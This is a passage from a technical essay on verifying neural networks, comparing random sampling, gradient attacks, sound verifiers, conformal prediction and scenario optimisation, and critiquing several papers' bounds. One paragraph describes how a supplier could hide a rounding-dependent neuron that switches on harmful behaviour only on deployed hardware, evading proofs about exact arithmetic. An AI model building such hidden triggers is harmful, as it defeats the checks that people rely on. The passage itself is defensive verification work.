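ACE estimates that about 13 percent of the characters have a local risk between 10^−15 and 10^−10. Some perturbations of such an image change its label, but 100,000 random perturbations have at most a one in 100,000 chance of including one that does.

Suppose "pedestrian" leads "clear road" by 5 points on an image of 1,000 pixels. Each pixel may change by up to two brightness levels in either direction, and changing one pixel by one level moves the lead by 0.01 points. An attacker can shift every pixel two levels in the direction that reduces the lead, which lowers it by 20 points and changes the prediction. Random changes mostly cancel out, and by Hoeffding's inequality the chance that they remove the whole lead is less than one in 10 trillion. A test with 3 million random perturbations would almost certainly find no failure and would correctly limit the failure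 rate to one in a million.

An attacker can use the network's gradient to find the harmful direction for each pixel, without luck or many attempts. Changing every pixel by one brightness level in that direction reduces the lead by 10 points, twice what is needed to change the label to "clear road".

The random test therefore provides little evidence about deliberate attacks, however many samples it uses. A team that expects attacks should also run a gradient search. If the search finds a failure, the image is not robust. Otherwise, a better search might still find one, and only a proof for the whole region can rule that out.

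### PT-LiRPA: sampled ranges inside a proof

Many sound verifiers start by computing a range that contains every possible input to each neuron. A common type of neuron, the ReLU, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the range includes both positive and negative values, the verifier bounds the ReLU above and below with straight lines. These combine into linear bounds on the whole network, which make it easy to compute a lower bound on the output. When the ranges are wide, the lines are far from the true function, so the final bound is loose.

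*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) replaces the proven ranges of each neuron's input with sampled ones. Its method, PT-LiRPA, runs the network on random perturbations and records the smallest and largest input each neuron receives. In a worked example with two inputs, the lowest possible output is −33.0. CROWN, a standard sound method, gives a lower bound of −42, and using sampled ranges raises it to −34.4.

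A sampled range is never wider than the true one, so it may exclude rare inputs. The two lines may not enclose the function at those inputs. The paper offers a weaker and a stronger guarantee for this.

The weaker one is a PAC guarantee for random perturbations, based on Wilks's limits. The paper's sample size for a single neuron, n ≥ ln(δ)/ln(1 − ε), is correct for one limit, but a range has two. In Wilks's example of 10 parts and 80 percent of the population, this formula gives a confidence of 0.89 instead of the correct 0.62. A range needs the sample size for k = 1, which at ε = δ = 0.05 is 93 draws for a single neuron instead of 59. This is easy to fix when sampling takes little compute.

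The stronger guarantee is meant to cover every input in the region. It uses extreme-value theory to estimate how far the true minimum lies below the smallest sampled values, based on the gaps between those values. This works if the smallest values follow a particular limiting pattern, which cannot be confirmed from a finite sample. In the worked example, applying the correction directly to the output gives a highest value of 18.83, but the true maximum is 18.89.

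The claim of 99 percent confidence for the whole region is also doubtful, because that confidence has to cover every limit in the network. The correction to each limit grows roughly as 1/p, where p is the permitted failure probability for that limit. A network with 1,000 neurons has 2,000 limits, so a total failure probability of 1 percent leaves p = 0.000005 for each. The paper reports average corrections of about 9 percent of a neuron's lowest sampled value, but at p = 0.01. At p = 0.000005 they would be about 2,000 times as large, which would make the ranges useless.

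The results are still useful as estimates. The table shows the largest per-pixel change each method certified for ReLU networks, averaged over ten images. Randomized smoothing certifies a modified classifier that takes a vote over noisy copies of the image.

| Network | CROWN | Randomized smoothing | PT-LiRPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers | 0.036 | 0.046 | 0.056 |
| Digits, 3 layers | 0.031 | 0.035 | 0.067 |
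| Small photographs, 5 layers | 0.0024 | 0.0078 | 0.0087 |
| Small photographs, 7 layers | 0.0020 | 0.0063 | 0.0047 |

Only the CROWN column contains proofs. For one image, Marzari and colleagues also computed the exact ranges of all ten outputs, and the PT-LiRPA ranges contained them all. The sampling, which used 350,000 inputs each time, added less than a second in total to the certification of each network.

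### A guaranteed range for the failure rate

A team can also put bounds on the failure rate itself without any δ. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues mention branch-and-bound methods that compute a lower and an upper bound on the probability of safe behaviour. Such a method divides the input region into boxes and runs a sound verifier on each. Suppose it proves that the network is safe in boxes holding 97 percent of the probability, proves that it fails throughout boxes holding 1 percent, and cannot decide the remaining 2 percent. The failure rate is then certainly between 1 and 3 percent. Splitting the undecided boxes into smaller ones narrows the range.

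This requires knowing the exact probability of each box under the input distribution, which nobody knows for camera images. The number of boxes also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Halving the range of each of 10 inputs gives 1,024 boxes, and doing the same for 30 inputs gives more than a billion.

### What sound verifiers can handle

Sound verifiers don't need an input distribution. Their developers compare them in an annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer, which discourages guessing. Whoever proposes a group of tasks sets their time limits, which can total at most six hours, for example 3.6 minutes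 for each of 100 tasks.

The 2026 report lists thirteen tools, and α,β-CROWN came first. It uses a graphics processor to compute linear bounds, and splits the problem into smaller cases when the bounds are too loose to decide it. It ran on a rented machine with a 24-gigabyte graphics card. The tasks included aircraft collision avoidance, image classifiers and a vision transformer.

Earlier tasks that Marzari and colleagues reused give an idea of the sizes:

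| Task | Network | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 5 inputs, 300 neurons | 116 s |
| Brightness distortions of small photographs | 363,000 parameters, 45,000 neurons | 300 s |
| Classification of small photographs | 17 convolutional layers and 2 linear layers | 200 s |

These groups were chosen because α,β-CROWN could not solve every task in time. When a verifier times out, it has neither proven nor disproven the property, and the team can only sample inputs or try a smaller region. The properties are also narrow, because a label that stays the same under small changes to an image can still be wrong.

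### The proven network and the deployed one

A correct proof may still apply to a slightly different network from the deployed one, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while computers round after each operation. Ladner and colleagues describe how this makes counterexamples hard to judge. An input close to the boundary may violate the property in one program and satisfy it in another, because the two add numbers in a different order.

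Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. Since 2026, the organisers have run each counterexample in one fixed software environment. The input must satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output misses its constraint by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the counterexample does not refute another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the reference program rounds too.

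Rounding can also matter far from any boundary. Suppose a neuron adds 100,000,000, then 1, then −100,000,000. The exact result is 1. Standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic cannot represent 100,000,001 and rounds it to 100,000,000, so the result is 0. If the hardware adds the two large numbers first, the result is 1. A dishonest supplier could use such a neuron to switch on harmful behaviour only on the car's hardware, and a proof about exact arithmetic would not cover it.

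The team can handle accidental rounding errors by using the verifier to prove a safety margin. If rounding changes the outputs by at most 0.0001, a proof that the correct label always leads by at least 0.001 guarantees that the deployed network also picks that label. To detect a hidden switch, the verifier would have to model the order and precision of every operation on the car's computer. A sampling test automatically includes all rounding if the team runs it on that computer with the final software. On an office server that adds numbers in a different order, the test could also miss the switch.

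## Choosing between a prediction set and a sampling test

A team can use a holdout test to measure how often a finished component fails, or construct a prediction set, which widens the component's output enough that it misses the truth at most a fraction ε of the time.

Suppose the car's classifier mislabels 120 of 1,000 fresh images, and the team wants ε = δ = 0.05. A holdout test on these images gives an upper limit of 13.8 percent on the error rate, so the team can't rely on single labels. If the team uses the images for calibration instead, it can allow 38 misses and set T to the 39th highest score. The resulting sets miss at most 5 percent of true labels, with 95 percent confidence. The classifier is no more accurate than before, but the car can allow for every label in the set.

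### One formula, with different things fixed in advance

Both methods use the binomial tail, but they differ in what the team has to settle before it sees the data.

| Method | Fixed before sampling | Taken from the sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout test | The component or set, δ | Number of failures k | Upper limit on the failure rate |
| Calibration | The score, ε, δ, k | Threshold T | A set with a miss rate of at most ε |

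Control engineers reached the same formula through scenario optimisation, which looks for the best design that satisfies a sample of constraints. For example, it might look for the cheapest controller that keeps a drone away from the walls in n sampled gusts of wind. The designer may discard k constraints to get a better design, and then wants to know how often that design will violate a new constraint.

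For convex problems with d adjustable numbers, Campi and Garatti published a bound in 2011 that holds however the designer picks the k discards. The violation rate is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

(k + d − 1 choose k) · Σ (from i = 0 to k + d − 1) (n choose i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(n − i) ≤ δ

Calibration is the scenario problem of making the threshold T as small as possible while keeping s_i ≤ T for all but k examples. T is the only adjustable number, so d = 1. The factor in front is then 1, the sum runs from 0 to k, and the left side is the binomial tail.

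*Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) proves that, if no scores tie, the failure probability for this problem is exactly the binomial tail. The theorem uses the k of the marginal rule, which gives a δ of about 0.48 for n = 999 and ε = 0.05. A remark in the paper gives a more useful version, in which the user can choose any k in advance.

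With d = 2 and k = 0, the bound reproduces Wilks's tolerance limits. For example, the smallest interval containing the measurements of 10 parts has two adjustable ends, so d = 2. For ε = 0.2, the sum in the bound is 0.38, so the confidence is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62, which matches Wilks's result.

More adjustable numbers require more data. At ε = δ = 0.05 with no discards, one number requires 59 samples and ten require 311. If the designer also discards ten constraints, the bound gains a factor of 92,378, and the requirement rises to about 980 samples. O'Sullivan and colleagues cite a later result that removes this factor if the designer discards in rounds, each time dropping the d constraints that determine the current best design. This lowers the requirement to about 550 samples. With a single threshold, each round drops the highest remaining score, as calibration already does.

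Calafiore (2026), in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, explains the average violation rate without any binomials. Add the new constraint to the sample, which makes n + 1. The old design can violate the new constraint only if it is one of the k that the enlarged problem discards or one of the d that determine its solution. All n + 1 constraints are interchangeable, so the chance of this is at most

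(k + d)/(n + 1)

For d = 1, this is the average miss rate of a prediction set. The argument also covers nonconvex designs, as long as removing any other constraint leaves the design unchanged. It gives no PAC guarantee, and Calafiore does not claim one for such designs.

### The dispute over neural reachable tubes

*Verification of neural reachable tubes via scenario optimization and conformal prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2024) applies both methods to a safety problem. A reachable tube is the set of starting states from which a system will end in a collision whatever it does. Computing it on a grid becomes impractical above about five dimensions, so a tool called DeepReach trains a neural network to approximate it. One test system has three cars, each with two position coordinates and a heading, for a total of nine dimensions.

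The network gives every state a safety value, and the states above a chosen level form the supposedly safe set. Lin and Bansal draw random states from this set, simulate each one under the learned controller, and count how many end in a collision. In one case, 731 of 3,684,118 did. With δ = 10^−16, the binomial tail gives an upper bound of 0.0265 percent on the unsafe share of the set.

Their earlier method could certify only sets with no unsafe samples. Allowing some unsafe samples raised the certified volume for the three cars from 0.56 to 0.81 but lowered the guaranteed safety level from 99.999 to 99.974 percent.

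The paper derives its bound in two ways. The first treats the unsafe samples as k discarded constraints in a scenario problem, and the second uses the negative of the smallest distance to a collision as a conformal score. Both give the same formula, and Lin and Bansal conclude that conformal prediction with a separate calibration set always reduces to scenario optimisation. This is correct when k is chosen in advance, but in their test k is the number of collisions, which is known only after the simulations have run.

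O'Sullivan and colleagues object that the scenario bound requires k to be fixed beforehand. Coppola and Mazo make the same objection to the conformal derivation. They also argue that, even with k fixed, conformal prediction cannot bound a failure rate when the scores are only 0 (safe) or 1 (unsafe).

### What two runs can show

In the example with two calibration runs, k is 1, so the binomial tail is 1 − ε² and the guarantee holds with confidence ε². Let p be the true share of unsafe runs.

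| Unsafe runs | Probability | T | Set for the next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | safe |
| 1 | 2p(1 − p) | 0 | safe |
| 2 | p² | 1 | safe, unsafe |

If p is at most ε, every set in the table has a miss rate of at most ε. If p is above ε, only the set in the last row does, because it contains every possible outcome. That row has probability p², which is more than ε², so the guarantee holds here too. Coppola and Mazo confirmed this in simulations with 50,000 pairs of runs at each of 99 values of ε.

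They conclude that someone who sees one safe run, one unsafe run and the set {safe} cannot infer that p is at most ε. They argue that bounding p requires a method for estimating proportions, such as Clopper-Pearson.

A PAC prediction set can be used to test, with confidence 1 − δ, whether the probability p of an unsafe outcome is at most ε. Suppose a team declares "p is at most ε" whenever the set contains only "safe", and declares nothing when it contains both outcomes. The declaration is false only if the set is {safe} and p is above ε. The miss rate of {safe} is p, so in that case the miss rate exceeds ε, and the PAC guarantee limits the probability of this to at most δ.

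With p = 0.6 and ε = 0.5, the team makes a false declaration 64 percent of the time, which is within the δ of 0.75 it had accepted. The Clopper-Pearson limits at the same δ are 13.4 percent after no unsafe runs, 50 percent after one and 100 percent after two, so they fall below p in the same 64 percent of cases. The example looks absurd mainly because its confidence level, 25 percent, is absurdly low. With 59 runs, k = 0 and ε = δ = 0.05, a system that is unsafe in 6 percent of runs gets the set {safe} with a probability of only 2.6 percent.

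A set that contains both outcomes therefore amounts to a failed test. Coppola and Mazo are right that the PAC guarantee still holds in that case, and that quoting it as evidence of safety without looking at the set is a serious mistake. The conformal limit is also coarser. With k = 1, it is 50 percent after either no unsafe runs or one, whereas Clopper-Pearson gives 13.4 percent after none.

The objection about k applies to Lin and Bansal's proof but does not invalidate their number. If the team fixes the safe set before sampling, the Clopper-Pearson limit allows for a random failure count and uses the same formula. A smaller problem is that Lin and Bansal compare several safety levels and choose one after seeing the counts. The failure probabilities then add up, but at δ = 10^−16 per level, a million levels would total only 10^−10.

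The same issue arises in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023), which bounds a robot's failure probability from simulated runs. The paper corrects for choosing the best of several controllers, and uses a simulated robot hand to show that the correction is necessary. Coppola and Mazo reject its claim that the conformal guarantee reduces to Clopper-Pearson for yes-or-no outcomes. The claim is right in one sense, because a team that applies the declaration rule at every ε and reports the smallest ε it can declare gets the Clopper-Pearson limit. This limit is too low only if the rule makes a false declaration at the level just below p, so the team doesn't have to divide δ.

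Coppola and Mazo published the criticism in a journal note in February 2025, and they repeat it unchanged in their abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference. Lin and Bansal do not appear to have published a reply.

### Three methods on one oscillator

In *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) accept the objection about k and compare the methods on the Duffing oscillator, a standard model of a nonlinear spring that can move chaotically. They fit an ellipse around the final states of 1,500 simulated runs, then test it on new runs with δ = 10^−9. They average the error bounds over 50 trials.

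| New samples | Holdout bound | Conformal bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.0226 | 0.0280 |
| 15,000 | 0.0073 | 0.0084 |

The conformal bound is higher because the paper sets k to the observed number of violations and divides δ by n + 1 to allow for every possible k. With five violations in 1,500 samples, the exact limit is 0.0222 at δ = 10^−9 and 0.0277 at δ = 10^−9/1,501, which reproduces the gap almost exactly. A team has no reason to accept this penalty, because it can use the full δ whether it keeps the ellipse and applies the holdout test or resizes the ellipse with a k chosen beforehand.

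Five is also the expected number of violations, because an ellipse in the plane has five adjustable numbers and the formula (k + d)/(n + 1) gives an average violation rate of 5/1,501, or about five in 1,500. The scenario bound with d = 5 and k = 0 is 0.0208, which is slightly better than the holdout result and uses only the samples that shaped the ellipse. The second batch of 1,500 runs therefore did not improve the bound. A batch of 15,000 does, and any holdout test would also help if the shape were too complicated for the scenario bound.

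In another comparison, Dietrich and colleagues shrink the ellipse using 1,047 samples, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 10^−9. The conformal method reduces the area by 3.2, from about 19.5, while the scenario method reduces it by only 0.2. They attribute the difference to the conformal method's greater need for data. Recomputing the numbers of permitted misses leads to a different explanation:

| Rule | Permitted misses k | Miss rate guaranteed at δ = 10^−9 |
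|---|---|---|
| Conformal set, as published | 51 | 10.0% |
| Scenario set, as published | 6 | 3.4% |
| Either method with the exact tail | 15 | 4.9% |

The conformal set is designed to have a miss rate of 5 percent on average. The sample size was chosen to keep the true rate within 5 percentage points of this target, so a rate of up to 10 percent is allowed. The miss rate is above 5 percent for about 46 percent of calibration samples.

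The scenario set has a PAC guarantee, but its k comes from an approximate formula:

k ≤ εn − √( 2εn ln(1/δ) )

This gives 5.77, which the paper rounds up to 6. The exact tail allows k = 15, and with that value both methods choose the same threshold from the same data and return the same ellipse.

The published sets were almost identical at a sample size of 72,347, because the safety margin is small compared with εn at that size. The conformal set leaves out 3,616 samples and the scenario set leaves out 3,231, while the exact tail allows about 3,270 to be left out.

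Dietrich and colleagues advise using the one-dimensional scenario method when a PAC guarantee is needed, because it requires fewer samples. That advice doesn't follow, since a PAC prediction set is the same method. They are right, however, to advise testing a finished set on fresh samples, or using scenario optimisation to design a set and certify it with the same data.

They also try to prove that the two methods agree for certain parameters. Their Proposition 1 takes k from the marginal rule, k = ε(n + 1) − 1, and also from the approximate scenario formula. Both can hold only if

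1 − ε = √( 2εn ln(1/δ) )

which forces εn down to about 1/(2 ln(1/δ)). For δ = 10^−9, this is 0.024, and k comes out at −0.98. A k of zero or more requires a δ above 0.6, so the proposition permits no discarded samples at any confidence that a team would want. The marginal rule leaves no safety margin and the scenario formula demands one, so the two cannot give the same k. The paper reports that solving its equations was numerically unstable and turns to large samples instead, but at δ = 10^−9 no finite threshold satisfies them.

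### Combining samples and proofs

A team can design a set with one batch of data and test it with another. In *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025) count how many fresh samples fall outside an estimated reachable set, then use the binomial tail to compute an upper limit on the probability that a new sample will fall outside it. This works for any shape, including one that a neural network learned. At ε = δ = 0.05, the test needs 59 fresh samples, all inside the set, however many parameters the shape has.

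Formal proofs can also reduce the number of labels a test needs. Suppose a verifier has proven a network correct throughout a region that holds a share v of all future inputs. Errors can then occur only outside it:

total error rate = (1 − v) × error rate outside the region

Say a team wants to show, with δ = 0.05, that the error rate is at most 0.1 percent. Without a proof, it needs 2,995 labelled examples with no errors. If a proof rules out errors in a region that contains at least 90 percent of inputs (v ≥ 0.9), the team only has to show that the error rate outside the region is at most 1 percent. With δ = 0.04, that takes 321 labelled examples from outside the region, again with no errors. The remaining 0.01 covers the estimate of v, which needs no labels. If at most 75 of 1,000 random inputs fall outside the region, v is at least 0.9 with 99 percent confidence.

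Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, promise a larger gain. For 100 test points with 5 percent errors, they calculate that a verified region with only 21 percent of the inputs halves the margin that Hoeffding's inequality adds to the observed error rate. Halving it with data alone would take four times as many test points. (Their table lists an increase of 4,300 percent, but their formula gives 300.)

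The proof mistakenly drops the test points inside the region because their loss is zero. The theorem concerns the gap between the true error rate and the observed losses, and a point with zero loss contributes the whole true error rate to that gap.

The bound fails, for example, when v = 0.5, the network is wrong on every input outside the region, n = 10,000 and δ = 10^−9. The true error rate is then 50 percent, and the theorem's margin is 2.6 percentage points. The observed rate is more than 2.6 points below the true rate with a probability of about 7 in 100 million, which is 70 times what the theorem allows. The correct formula multiplies Hoeffding's margin by √(1 − v), so a region with 21 percent of the inputs reduces the margin by 11 percent, and halving it requires a region with 75 percent of the inputs.

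For camera images, v is practically zero. Verifiers prove that a label stays the same near a particular photograph, and a new photograph almost never falls that close to an old one. The method is more promising for networks with few inputs, such as the collision-avoidance network, which has five. The proof must also show that the output is correct as well as unchanged. Walker and Lomuscio leave the practical use of their idea to future work.

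Prediction sets can also use certificates, as robust sets do to protect against bounded attacks. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* scores each label on random noisy copies of the input and reduces the result to a yes or no. Coverage on unaltered inputs holds for any number of copies because the method treats calibration examples and new inputs the same way. The guarantee against attacks needs a correction for the limited number of copies.

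### Which method for which task

The table gives the smallest amount of data that can support each claim at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

| Task | Method | Data needed | Assumptions | Claim earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a finished component | Holdout test | 299 fresh labelled examples, no failures | i.i.d. inputs; component fixed before the test | It fails on at most 1% of inputs |
| Widen its output | PAC prediction set | 299 labelled examples | i.i.d. inputs; score and k fixed before calibration | The sets miss at most 1% of true outputs |
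| Refuse doubtful inputs | Separate tests of 20 candidate thresholds | 597 accepted labelled examples for a threshold, no errors | i.i.d. inputs; candidates fixed in advance | At most 1% of accepted inputs get a wrong label |
| Prove a local property | Sound verifier | None | A formal property; a network the tool can handle; rounding covered by a margin | The property holds for every input in the region |
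| Check a local property of a larger network | Random sampling | 299 runs of the network, no violations, no labels | A chosen distribution over the region | At most 1% of random inputs violate it |

The claims in the first three rows and the last row hold with 95 percent confidence. In practice, a team needs more data than the minimum, because even a good component can easily fail a test that allows no failures.

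When the only outcomes are "safe" and "unsafe", widening the output can't help. The holdout test is the better choice because it gives an upper limit on the failure rate however many failures occur. When the output is a label or a distance, the team can start with the holdout test and calibrate only if the result is unacceptable. The team can use the same examples for both if it fixed the component and the score beforehand and split δ between the two claims. With 1,000 examples and ε = 0.05, halving δ from 0.05 to 0.025 lowers the permitted misses from 38 to 36.

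The choice also depends on what the team expects to change later. The team with the braking car could count collisions instead. If none of its 1,000 recorded approaches ended in a collision, the collision rate is at most 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence, a stronger result than the 1 percent from the prediction set and the proof. But that result applies only to the car as tested, so if the manufacturer later fits weaker brakes, the team has to record new approaches. The prediction set for the distance stays valid because it covers only the images before braking starts, and the team just has to recalculate the stopping distance.
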